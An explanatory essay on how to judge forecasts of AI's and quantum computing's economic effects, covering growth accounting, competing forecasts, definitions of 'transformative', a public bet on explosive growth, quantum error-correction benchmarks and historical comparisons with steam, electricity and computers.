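# Will AI and quantum computing be transformative? How to judge the forecasts of their economic effects

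## AI, quantum computing and the range of forecasts

Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing to change the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, while others expect very little change. For AI, the argument is mostly about how much faster the economy will grow each year. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025) collected fourteen published forecasts in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*. In ten of them, AI adds between about 0.1 and 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. The other four are higher, and the highest comes from a model in which the world economy grows 30% a year. The published estimates for quantum computing are sums of money, ranging from billions of dollars to trillions.

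Some of the gap between the lowest and highest estimates of AI's economic effects exists because researchers answered different questions. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize in 2024, calculated that AI would raise US productivity by at most 0.71% in total over ten years, and he thinks even that may be too high. GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, gives economic growth of 30% a year by 2035 on its default settings, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not personally predict growth like that for the United States over the next decade. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia and Donghyun Suh calculated growth of 18% a year if machines could do all work within 20 years, but gave no probability of that happening.

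### What the growth figures measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year, and economic growth is the yearly rise in GDP after removing inflation. If a country's whole output is 1,000 loaves of bread one year and 1,020 the next, growth is 2%. If an AI scheduling tool raises the second year's output to 1,030, growth is 3%. That increase can be described as one percentage point or as 50% faster growth. Read literally, "AI will raise growth by 1%" would mean a rise from 2% to 2.02%, but hardly anyone who writes it means that.

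If the bakery still has the same number of bakers, its labour productivity (output per worker, or per hour worked) also rose 3%. But suppose it bought 3% more oven capacity as well. Economists usually credit machines and buildings with about a third of output, and workers with the rest, so the ovens explain one point of the three. The remainder, which neither more bakers nor more ovens can explain, is growth in total factor productivity (TFP):

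$$\text{TFP growth} = 3\% - \tfrac{2}{3}\times 0\% - \tfrac{1}{3}\times 3\% = 2\%$$

The ratio of labour productivity gains to TFP gains is also roughly three to two in real forecasts. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel multiply a TFP gain by about 1.5 to get the gain in labour productivity. The conversion matters because Cunningham's table puts both measures in one column. Goldman Sachs forecast a gain of 1.5 points in labour productivity, which is equivalent to about 1 point of TFP, the measure Acemoglu estimated. Converting the Goldman Sachs figure narrows the gap between the two forecasts, but a large gap remains.

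The table below gives seven of the fourteen entries. The other forecasters in it are the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a US university group that projects the effects of policy.

| Forecaster | What the figure measures | Effect per year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | US TFP | +0.07 points |
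| Penn Wharton, 2025 | US productivity and GDP | +0.15 points |
| IMF, 2025 | Productivity in Europe | +0.2 points |
| OECD, 2024 | US TFP | +0.25 to 0.6 points |
| Goldman Sachs, 2023 | US labour productivity | +1.5 points |
| Korinek and Suh, 2024 | GDP growth if AI can do all work within 20 years | 18% in total |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | World output growth by 2035, default settings | 30% in total |

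The fourteen entries also represent considerably fewer than fourteen independent opinions. IMF economists and a team writing for the European Central Bank used Acemoglu's method, and Penn Wharton reused one of his main inputs. The Bank for International Settlements simply assumed 1.5 extra percentage points of productivity growth, citing Goldman Sachs among its reasons. Agreement among the low forecasts that share a formula is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, and so is agreement among the forecasts near 1.5 points.

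Confusing totals with annual rates causes worse errors. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a useful guide to the dispute, compares Acemoglu's 0.71% with Korinek's 18% and describes a 25-fold difference. But 0.71% is a ten-year total and 18% is an annual rate, so the difference per year is about 250-fold.

Growth compounds, so these gaps widen quickly. An economy of size 100 that grows 2% a year reaches 122 after ten years. Acemoglu's addition raises that to about 123, and Goldman's raises it to 141. At 30% a year, the economy reaches 1,379. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a debate on explosive growth, equates ten years of growth at 20% with about 90 years at 2%, the twentieth-century rate.

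AI Frontiers traces the disagreement to three questions. The first is which tasks AI can do, and in particular whether larger systems will be able to do work such as diagnosing a patient or teaching a class. The second is how quickly firms, regulators and courts will let the technology in. Goldman Sachs is not very worried about delays, because it treats AI as a general-purpose technology, one that spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions, as steam and electricity did. The OECD's economists expect more obstacles. The third is whether AI can take over research itself, so that the supply of new ideas grows with the supply of computer chips instead of the number of scientists. This question accounts for the gap between the forecasts of 1.5 and 30.

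### What a quantum computer does

An ordinary computer stores information in bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A quantum computer uses qubits, physical systems such as single atoms or tiny superconducting circuits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 until measured. Popular accounts, such as *Quantum Computing's Revolutionary Promise Is Bringing Real-World Solutions* (2026), often point out that a few hundred qubits can represent more possibilities than there are atoms in the observable universe. This is true but rather misleading, because a measurement returns only one of those possibilities, so the machine cannot try every answer and pick the best. The algorithm has to make the wrong answers cancel one another, as waves do, while the right ones reinforce. Researchers know how to do this for only some problems, and those include almost none of the work offices do on computers.

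*Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers* (Proctor, Hart and colleagues, 2026) describes the promising problems as those that need enormous computations on ordinary machines but comparatively small programs on quantum ones. Its candidates include certain models of materials, molecules whose electrons interact strongly, and factoring large numbers.

Factoring is the famous case because RSA, an encryption method from 1977 that still protects much internet traffic, depends on factoring being hard. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product is extremely hard. In RSA-2048, the common standard, the product has 617 decimal digits (Farkas, 2026, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*). In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer could recover the primes efficiently.

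Shor's algorithm factors a number by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, one can start with the powers of 7 and keep the remainder after dividing each by 15. The remainders run 7, 4, 13, 1 and then repeat, so the cycle has length four. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7 squared, or 49. The numbers on either side of 49 are 48, which shares the factor 3 with 15, and 50, which shares the factor 5. For a 617-digit number, the cycle is too long for an ordinary computer to find, but a quantum computer can use cancelling waves to expose the repetition.

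The obstacle is errors, which occur when heat, stray fields and imperfect control disturb qubits. Proctor and colleagues give the rule of thumb that a machine whose operations fail with probability ε can run programs of about 1/(2ε) operations. At one failure per thousand operations, that is about 500. Current methods for breaking RSA-2048 encryption take about 700 million Toffoli gates, which are one type of operation.

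Engineers therefore spread the information of one reliable logical qubit over many error-prone physical qubits, so that a few failures do no harm. The extra parts bring extra failures of their own, and the scheme only pays if the physical error rate *p* is below a threshold. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, give the relation for a common family of codes:

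$$p_L \propto \left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{th}}}\right)^{\frac{d+1}{2}}$$

Here $p_L$ is the logical error rate, $p_{\text{th}}$ is the threshold, and *d*, the code distance, measures how much redundancy the code has. If *p* is a twelfth of the threshold, raising *d* from one odd number to the next cuts the logical error rate twelvefold. If *p* is above the threshold, adding qubits increases the logical error rate.

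### Where the two technologies stand in late 2026

AI is in mass use, and the strongest systems solve open research problems. On November 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released four papers on results that an internal version of its Claude model had found. One describes new ways for a quantum computer to attack the encryption standards meant to replace RSA. Martin (2026) reports in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that the attack would take more operations than the universe has atoms. It therefore puts nobody's data at risk, but it is still evidence of what AI can do.

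AI use inside businesses, which is what would show up in GDP, is much further behind. According to US Census Bureau data cited by AI Frontiers in May 2026, AI implementation was below 10% in most sectors.

Quantum computing is at a far earlier stage than AI. Proctor and colleagues ran the same family of test programs on leading machines and recorded the largest that each could complete reliably. Google's Willow, with 105 qubits, managed 216 operations. IBM's ibm_boston has more qubits, 156, but managed only 204, so qubit count is a poor way to rank machines. Helios, a 98-qubit machine from the company Quantinuum, reached 1,504. On the same scale, breaking RSA-2048 encryption takes about 250 million operations, more than 100,000 times what Helios managed. Several of the authors work at Quantinuum, and their score favours program size over speed, although Willow runs its operations about 66,000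 times faster than Helios. Neither caveat does much to narrow the gap between current machines and what breaking RSA-2048 requires.

Results on error correction are more encouraging. Lavasani and colleagues, a Quantinuum team, stored a logical qubit on Helios using 13, then 37, then 73 physical qubits. The error rate per round of checking fell from about 550 in a million to 38 and then to 5. Hughes (2026), in *A new record in quantum error correction*, reported the last figure as a record low of 0.0005%. It comes from three failures in 29,000 runs, so the true rate could easily be 3 or 9 in a million. The 73-qubit version also only stored information, and Helios is too small to run the team's two-qubit test programs at that level of protection. When Proctor and colleagues ran their benchmark on Helios with a simpler error-correcting code, the score dropped from 1,504 to 40, so for now error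 correction takes away more computing power than it adds.

Headline counts of logical qubits also need careful reading. *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection* (Ivezic, 2026) examines a machine that got 30 logical qubits from 80 atoms, fewer than three atoms each. Its code can detect errors but not correct them, so these 30 logical qubits are not equivalent to 30 of the 73-qubit kind.

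Several groups now report calculations that ordinary computers cannot match. In July 2026 IBM (2026) and the University of Chicago ran a program on 70 logical qubits in about 15 minutes, which they say would take leading classical methods an infeasible time. The program produced samples from a complicated pattern, a task chosen to be hard and checkable. It used 468 T gates, a type of operation that takes a lot of resources to protect from errors. Breaking RSA-2048 encryption would need nearly three billion, by Proctor and colleagues' conversion. On the same day IBM (2026) and the software firm Qedma announced a simulation of the physics of materials on up to 74 qubits, which is closer to something a customer might want. Greene (2026), in *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'*, describes three such experiments and an open invitation to refute them, which is sensible because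 better classical algorithms could still catch up.

None of this is yet a commercial application. The computer scientist Ben Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, says that the quantum computers on sale do nothing useful. Others are more optimistic but vague about timing. According to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Quantum Computing's First Real-world Payoff May Come In Energy Solutions* (2026), companies are testing uses in power grids and solar materials, but the biggest breakthroughs are probably "years, if not decades, away".

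### Who makes the forecasts

Economists use models that fit past technologies, and a wild forecast would hurt their reputations more than a dull one. Staff at AI companies see systems before the public does, but many own shares in their employers, whose spending only makes sense if forecasts of large economic effects are right. Insiders who publish dramatic figures may not be typical, though. In the survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median AI company employee expected US growth of 2.5% a year, the same as the median economist. Superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, have that record to protect and usually have little to gain from promoting the technology. But they earned it mostly on questions that closed within about a year, which is little preparation for forecasting 2035.

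The people who know most about quantum computing are physicists, and many of them build the machines or depend on grants to study them. For example, the hardware maker Alice & Bob estimated that 22,593 of its own qubits could break RSA-2048 in three days, a figure that Ivezic (2026) critiques in *Alice & Bob*. Executives' interest is more obvious. Quantinuum went public in June 2026, and in December its chief executive, Raj Hazra, was pitching a drug-discovery business worth "billions", as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *A quantum CEO says AI gets 10,000 drug candidates down to 500*. Consultancies sell advice on preparing for new technology, so they benefit from almost any forecast that gives clients a reason to start now. In an analysis covered by Perozo (2026) in *Quantum has major emissions savings potential, report finds*, the BCG Institute presents even the industry's slow deployment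 as a reason to plan ahead.

A stake in the answer does not make a forecast wrong, and the work of judging one is much the same whoever made it:

1. Define the claim. "Transformative" usually means an effect comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, but many people use it for much less.
2. Compare it with what steam, electricity and computers did, and how long they took.
3. Estimate the size of the effect, from the tasks AI changes and the research it might speed up, or from the problems a quantum computer would solve.
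4. Estimate the timing, which for quantum computing depends on when the machines become large and reliable enough.
5. Ask several kinds of expert, and find out where they part ways.
6. Score earlier forecasts against what happened.
7. Check the claim against economic data and market prices.

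## Deciding what would count as transformative

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then head of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, put the chance of "transformative AI" within 20 years at 10% or more. Scoring that forecast in 2036 will require a clear definition of "transformative".

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, gave a rough definition and a detailed one. Roughly, transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under the detailed definition, AI qualifies if it meets any of these conditions:

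- It could do all the work of human scientists, unaided, in developing a technology that people later credit as the main driver of such a transition.
- It could do, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

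Only the condition on jobs and wages contains a number, and it concerns what AI could do, not what people use it for. An AI company could plausibly meet it while GDP kept growing at 2% a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) write that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth of 4 to 5% a year a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years.

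Similarly, the 2036 forecast is about when someone develops transformative AI, as Luke Muehlhauser explains in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. The AI's effects might come later, so ordinary GDP figures in 2036 would not refute the forecast. Muehlhauser also found that most people who encountered the definition pictured much too small a change. To correct this, he charted six measures of human well-being and empowerment across recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution is far larger than the changes during the Black Death and both world wars.

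### Grading the change

People also use "transformative" for smaller effects. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, try to bring order to this with three grades. All three require a change that is irreversible in practice, meaning that no motivated group could undo it even with the necessary knowledge and resources. The grades differ in how broad and how extreme the change is:

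- "Narrowly transformative" AI would change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
- "Transformative" AI would change most important aspects of life, as electricity did, probably with a general rise in productivity.
- "Radically transformative" AI would match the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Karnofsky's "transformative" therefore means the same as their "radically transformative", so two people could agree on everything AI will do and still disagree about whether to call it transformative.

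The grades are useful for effects that barely affect GDP, such as surveillance that makes a dictatorship impossible to remove. They are less useful for scoring a forecast, because Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each one by AI's *potential* to cause the change, and decades without that change may not prove the forecast wrong.

The statistician Nate Silver proposed a finer scale in his 2024 book *On the Edge*, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. The Technological Richter Scale has ten levels and is logarithmic, like the earthquake scale. Inventions at each level are ten times as powerful as those one level below and about a tenth as common. Level 1 is a half-formed idea, level 4 is an invention that somebody pays for, and level 6 runs from Post-it notes to the video recorder.

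| Level | Silver's description | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Automobiles, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the planet | AI taking humanity's dominant position |

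Karnofsky's threshold is at about level 9, judging by where the table places agriculture. The scale works well in surveys because people with very different ideas about AI can all answer in the same terms. For example, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes the probabilities that panels gave to each level by 2040. The experts gave level 8 the highest probability.

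The scale has no unit, so people can place the same technology at different levels. Silver puts blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, in the 7s. Mowshowitz moved it down to a low 6 at best after it lost badly to several level 6 inventions in a poll he ran. Because the scale is logarithmic, they disagree roughly tenfold about a technology that already exists. Silver places nuclear weapons at 9 because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, who consider the breadth of the effect rather than the stakes, use them to illustrate their lowest grade. Silver's scale also measures only the size of an effect, so a level 10 outcome could be wonderful or catastrophic.

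### Levels and growth rates

A growth threshold avoids most of these arguments because government statisticians publish growth figures on a schedule, but forecasters still have to choose the threshold. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, describes AI's effects as transformative in a scenario where GDP growth reaches 15% a year by 2030. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* sets the strict threshold for explosive growth at 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI could speed up growth about tenfold, as the industrial revolution did. For the United States, that would mean going from about 2% to 20%.

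These rates are easy to write down and hard to picture. Moll and Imas recommend choosing a level first: decide how many times richer people will be in 15 years, then work back to the annual growth rate. If *L* is the number of times richer, the rate is

$$g = L^{1/15} - 1$$

Being twice as rich (*L* = 2) requires growth of 4.7% a year, and being ten times as rich requires 16.6%. The table applies the same arithmetic to rates that Moll and Imas quote from people in the AI industry.

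| Growth per year | Times richer after 15 years | After 30 years | Whose figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.3 | 1.8 | Roughly the current US rate |
| 4.7% | 2 | 4 | Within Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5% |
| 10% | 4.2 | 17 | Low end for Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic |
| 15% | 8.1 | 66 | High end for Amodei |
| 16.6% | 10 | 100 | Moll and Imas's example |
| 30% | 51 | 2,620 | Leopold Aschenbrenner, author of the essay *Situational Awareness* |
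| 100% | 32,768 | About a billion | Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, who advises planning for "economic doublings" in the 2030s |

A burst of 30% annual growth need not last 15 years, so it would be unfair to hold these forecasters to the right-hand columns. But anyone who expects it to last that long should be willing to defend the prediction that the economy will be 51 times as large.

After a slow start, growth has to be even faster later. Suppose growth stays at 2% a year for five years. For people to be twice as rich in year 15 as at the start, growth would have to average 6.1% a year over the remaining ten years. For them to be ten times as rich, it would have to average about 25%.

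Growth thresholds also measure how fast change happens, unlike comparisons with the industrial revolution. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone date that revolution in Britain from the mid-18th to the mid-19th century. A tenfold rise in income over 100 years requires only 2.3% growth a year. AI could therefore change life as much as steam and factories did without growth ever reaching 15% in a year.

A higher level of output doesn't imply permanently faster growth either. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, give the example of the light bulb. Productivity grew faster while people were adopting it, then growth fell back once the market was saturated, although output per hour stayed higher. If AI worked like that and raised output by 15% over ten years, it would add about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth for a decade and nothing afterwards.

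### A bet with exact terms

Moll has bet money on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which five people agreed to on the social network X in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill bet $10,000 on very fast growth against Moll's $40,000. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen also bet on very fast growth, with $25,000 each, and Andrew Ho bet $100,000 against each of them.

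MacAskill's side wins if US real GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above its previous peak, meaning the highest figure for any quarter at least one year earlier. This wording rules out rebounds from recessions. If output per person fell from 100 to 90 and recovered to 105 a year later, it would have grown almost 17% in that year but be only 5% above the previous peak.

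The bet will be settled using figures from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). If a first release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the bureau's third estimate, and later revisions do not change the result. Only humans count as people, even if official statistics one day include AI systems in the population. The parties also indexed the payments to inflation. In November, EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) gave Moll's stake as $80,000 against $20,000 and named two further participants, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Robin Hanson. Neither those amounts nor the two additional participants appear in the August terms, though the odds are the same.

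At odds of four to one, MacAskill breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%, so he probably thinks the chance is higher and Moll probably thinks it is lower. This inference is approximate, because $40,000 would matter less in a country that had suddenly become much richer. That is less of a concern for MacAskill, whose winnings would go to charity.

The terms are clear about who pays whom, but they leave a lot about AI undecided. If GDP per person grew 14% a year from 2027 to 2033, Americans would be two and a half times as rich and Moll would still win. He would also win if growth were 1%, so winning would not show that his 4 to 5% baseline was right. A boom that began in 2034 would come too late to count. And despite the bet's title, nobody has to show that AI caused the growth.

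### Gains that GDP does not count

Moll and Imas acknowledge that GDP may not fully capture the welfare gains from AI. Suppose a family stops paying $40 for a weekly maths lesson because a free AI tutor teaches their child equally well. The family is better off, but measured spending on tutoring falls. If they spend the $40 on something else, GDP may not fall, but it still leaves out the value of the free lessons.

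Investment also distorts the figures. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP can overstate AI's immediate contribution, because it includes huge spending on equipment, while understating wider productivity gains. Companies often record the cost of training a model as a running expense instead of an investment, which is part of the problem. Growth could therefore cross a threshold too early because of a building boom, or too late because the gains from useful software are undercounted.

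Some bettors measure energy use as well as output. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Explosive Growth Bet*, describes a wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders on whether AI will supercharge growth by 2043. Barnett can win if either the world's real output or its primary energy use exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30%. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* explains a worry Karnofsky had when he made his own bet with Caplan, that AI systems might produce enormous quantities of goods for their own purposes, outside any country's accounts. Official output figures might miss all of these goods, but the energy used to make them would be hard to hide.

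Energy use doesn't capture the value of the free maths lessons, though. A claim about welfare is better judged by a more direct measure, such as life expectancy or hours of leisure.

### Four claims about quantum computers

"Quantum computers will beat ordinary ones" can mean at least four things, each harder to achieve than the one before:

1. A quantum computer beats classical machines on some task, whether or not anyone needs the answer.
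2. It beats them on a useful task.
3. It does the useful task faster than a classical computer of the same cost, which is called quantum economic advantage.
4. Enough people use such machines, on enough valuable problems, to change the economy.

The sampling experiment by IBM and the University of Chicago is a good test case for these distinctions. It meets the first standard if classical methods cannot match it, but it fails the second because no customer wanted the samples.

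The cost comparison has to be tied to a useful task. If no classical computer can finish the task, none of the same price can either, so without this condition the experiment might appear to pass the third standard while failing the second. Beating a classical computer at a worthless task saves nobody any money, and the experiment had no measurable effect on the economy.

A result could also be useful without being cost-effective. Suppose a quantum computer could simulate a battery material in an hour, while a company's existing classical machine takes a day. If the company could spend the same money on enough classical machines to finish in half an hour, it should buy those instead. Even a quantum computer that did the work more cheaply than classical machines might do little to change the economy. A business earning $3 billion a year from quantum drug discovery would be a great success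 for its investors, but its earnings would equal about 0.01% of US GDP.

A better classical algorithm can overturn a claim of the first kind, so a forecast should say whether the quantum computer must beat the classical methods known at the time of the experiment or those known when the forecast is settled.

Code-breaking fits this list badly. A machine that could read encrypted messages would be very useful to a spy agency and might permanently change security, but it would add almost nothing to economic output. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's term "narrowly transformative" describes it better than any estimate of its monetary value.

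### A checklist for forecasts

"AI will transform the American economy" could become "US real GDP per person in the last quarter of 2035 will be at least twice its level in the last quarter of 2025, according to the BEA's first estimate." That requires growth of about 7.2% a year. A reader may think the threshold too high or too low, but will be able to find out whether the forecast came true. The same five details are worth looking for in any forecast:

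1. The quantity. "GDP per person" is better than "the economy", and "hours to simulate this molecule to this accuracy" is better than "quantum advantage". If AI's own contribution is the point, the forecast also needs a way to separate it from everything else.
2. The threshold. Convert growth rates into levels, and check that the author would accept both.
3. The date, and whether it applies to the invention or to its effects. Karnofsky's 2036 applies to the invention.
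4. The baseline. Korinek and colleagues summarise one scenario by saying that GDP rises 8% by 2030. As total growth over four years, that would be about 1.9% a year, which is nothing unusual. As a gain on top of normal growth, which is presumably what they mean, it would roughly double the growth rate.
5. Who settles it. A statistical agency with no stake is ideal. In the bet with Karnofsky, Caplan is the judge of his own case, with backup adjudicators whom he chose himself. That can work between people who trust each other, but it gives outsiders less reason to accept the result.

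## Comparing with steam, electricity and computers

One way to forecast a new technology's effect is to look at what similar technologies did. Forecasters call these similar cases a reference class. For AI, the usual reference class is the general-purpose technologies, above all steam, electricity and computers. Economic historians have estimated how much these added to growth and how long that took, but their estimates are a guide to AI or quantum computing only if the new technology is of the same kind.

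The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described general purpose technologies in 1995. *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2022) uses Bresnahan's later wording of the three criteria: wide use, continued improvement, and inventions in the industries that use the technology.

Technologies such as electricity can have large effects because they prompt further inventions. A better oven makes bakers more productive once, but electricity led other firms to invent washing machines, vacuum cleaners and refrigerators. Demand from those firms gave suppliers a reason to improve electricity generation, which made further inventions worthwhile.

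### How much each technology added

Growth accounting divides a country's growth among its sources. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts uses it to estimate how much steam added to the growth of labour productivity in Britain. He counts the gains from workers having more steam power and from each unit of it becoming cheaper to supply.

Steam engines in factories and mines added 0.14 percentage points a year to growth between 1870 and 1910. About 0.09 points came from the increase in steam power per worker, which grew 3.9% a year. That rate is multiplied by the engine owners' share of national income, 2.2%. The other 0.05 points or so came from cheaper power. The yearly cost of one horsepower fell from £7.90 to £4.00 in constant prices. On the 9.66 million horsepower in use at the end of the period, that saved £37.7 million, or 1.84% of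 GDP, which is then spread over the 40 years. Railways added another 0.07 points a year and steamships 0.10.

The calculation for electricity is rougher. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that TFP growth in US manufacturing rose from 0.7% a year in 1889–1909 to 5.3% in 1919–29. Manufacturing was about a quarter of the economy, so this increase added a little over one percentage point a year to national TFP growth. The estimate overstates electricity's effect in factories, because other changes there in the 1920s also raised productivity, but it leaves out homes, shops and offices.

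| Technology | Country and period | Points added to annual productivity growth |
|---|---|---|
| Steam | Britain, 1760–1800 | 0.01 |
| Steam | Britain, 1800–30 | 0.02 |
| Steam | Britain, 1830–50 | 0.20 |
| Steam | Britain, 1850–70 | 0.41 |
| Steam | Britain, 1870–1910 | 0.31 |
| Electricity | US, 1919–29 | Roughly 1 |
| Computers and communications | US, 1974–90 | 0.68 |
| Computers and communications | US, 1991–95 | 0.87 |
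| Computers and communications | US, 1996–2001 | 1.79 |

Some writers cite 0.38 and 0.21 for the last two steam periods. Those figures come from a working paper, Crafts (2003), which left out steamships.

Steam added almost nothing to national productivity during the classic decades of the industrial revolution. James Watt patented his engine in 1769, but steam did not catch up with water power until 1830. Early engines burned too much coal to be worth buying in most places. Newcomen engines, which came before Watt's, used about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower per hour. Watt's used 12.5, and by the early twentieth century the best engines used 2.

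Railways provided 0.26 of the 0.41 points at steam's peak. The first major line opened in 1830, 61 years after Watt's patent, so an estimate based only on what steam saved in pumping water out of mines would have missed most of its eventual effect. A forecast for AI that counts only today's uses could be too low for the same reason.

Computers added more per year than steam ever did, even in 1974–90, when economists complained that they could find no effect. Crafts suggests the real paradox may be that people expected so much. The comparison slightly favours computers because US statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, which he estimates adds a little under 0.2 percentage points to the computer figures. Neither set of figures includes wider benefits, such as the gains when firms reorganise around the technology.

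By these standards, the Goldman Sachs forecast of 1.5 points of labour productivity growth is high but not unprecedented. Acemoglu's forecast of 0.07 points of TFP growth a year is far below the 0.27 points that the computer industry alone contributed in 1974–90. No technology in the class has produced growth of 30% a year.

However, a technology can contribute a lot to growth without raising the growth rate by the same amount. Computers and communications supplied half of US productivity growth in 1974–90, yet total productivity growth was only 1.36% a year. Today's growth of roughly 2% already includes the contribution of older technologies. If that contribution shrinks while AI's grows, AI could eventually supply 1.5 percentage points of growth while the overall rate rises by much less.

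### Why factories gained little from electric motors at first

The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the big gains in American factories came about 40 years later. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1991 paper, *Computer and Dynamo*, and David and Wright develop his explanation.

In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Owners who bought electric motors often used them to turn sections of the same shafts, which was called group drive. Group drive could save energy, but it left the building and the order of the work much as before.

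The larger gains came from unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a lighter, single-storey building. Managers could arrange the machines in the order materials moved through them and alter one department without shutting down the whole plant.

But a factory built for steam still worked, and few owners wanted to scrap one. Electricity also remained fairly expensive until large regional power stations brought prices down after about 1914. Firms finally built new plants in the 1920s because power was cheap and conditions were good for investment. Electricity's share of the power used in manufacturing rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. Productivity growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

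Changes in the labor market may also have contributed to the growth in American productivity. The First World War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and industrial wages rose 50 to 70% relative to prices in about a decade. Employers responded by hiring more selectively and keeping workers longer. Britain also electrified quickly, but its manufacturing TFP growth rose only from 0.6% to 1.9% a year, far less than in America. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to American high schools, which supplied workers who could easily learn new routines.

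A law firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else is doing roughly what factories did with group drive. If David is right, the early gains from AI should be small whether it eventually proves very powerful or disappointing, so the dynamo story is not evidence that a boom is coming.

### Testing a technology before the gains arrive

A general-purpose technology is easy to recognise a century later. Researchers who want an earlier answer have mostly used patents. If later patents in many fields cite an invention, it has probably led to further inventions in those fields. In 2004, for example, Moser and Nicholas tested whether electricity was a general-purpose technology by counting how often patents from 1976 to 2002 cited patents from the 1920s.

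This is still slow, because citations take about a decade to become informative. Patents also record what firms invent rather than what they use, and the US patent office spreads AI patents across many categories. The economist Sergio Petralia avoids the wait for citations by measuring how fast the number of patents for a technology grows and how many categories they appear in.

In a 2023 paper in *Research Policy*, Goldfarb and colleagues looked for an earlier sign in job postings, because firms usually have to hire people before they can do much with a technology. They searched 202 million US postings from January 2010 to October 2019 for 21 technologies from the consultancy Gartner's "hype cycle" lists. Five of these, including data science and big data, overlapped so heavily with machine learning that the researchers used machine learning to represent them, leaving 16 technologies to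 rank.

To measure how widely industries used each technology, they calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if demand for the skill is equal across industries and 1 if one industry has all of it. They repeated the calculation for research jobs alone, as a sign of invention in the industries that use the technology. To measure continued improvement, they used the number of research postings and their share of all the technology's postings. The table shows six of the 16 technologies in 2019, with their ranks.

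| Technology | Gini, all jobs | Research postings | Research share | Gini, research jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 0.65 (5th) | 19,772 (1st) | 13.0% (4th) | 0.60 (1st) |
| Cloud computing | 0.62 (3rd) | 11,274 (2nd) | 1.9% (13th) | 0.63 (2nd) |
| Robotics | 0.57 (2nd) | 6,405 (3rd) | 6.1% (7th) | 0.64 (3rd) |
| Telecommunications | 0.55 (1st) | 6,354 (4th) | 1.6% (14th) | 0.74 (5th) |
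| Nanotechnology | 0.90 (14th) | 441 (12th) | 40.8% (2nd) | 0.94 (13th) |
| Quantum computing | 0.95 (16th) | 378 (13th) | 5.9% (8th) | 0.95 (15th) |

Machine learning is the only one of the 16 technologies in the top five on every measure, and Goldfarb and colleagues conclude that it and its related technologies are relatively likely to be general-purpose. They also found that the job postings helped to predict patent counts five years later, even after allowing for past patents. The research share is the least convincing measure, because the gene-editing method CRISPR ranks first on it, with 71%, and technologies with a high share tend to have fewer patents. The ranking only compares the 16 technologies with each other, since nobody knows what electricity would have scored in 1890.

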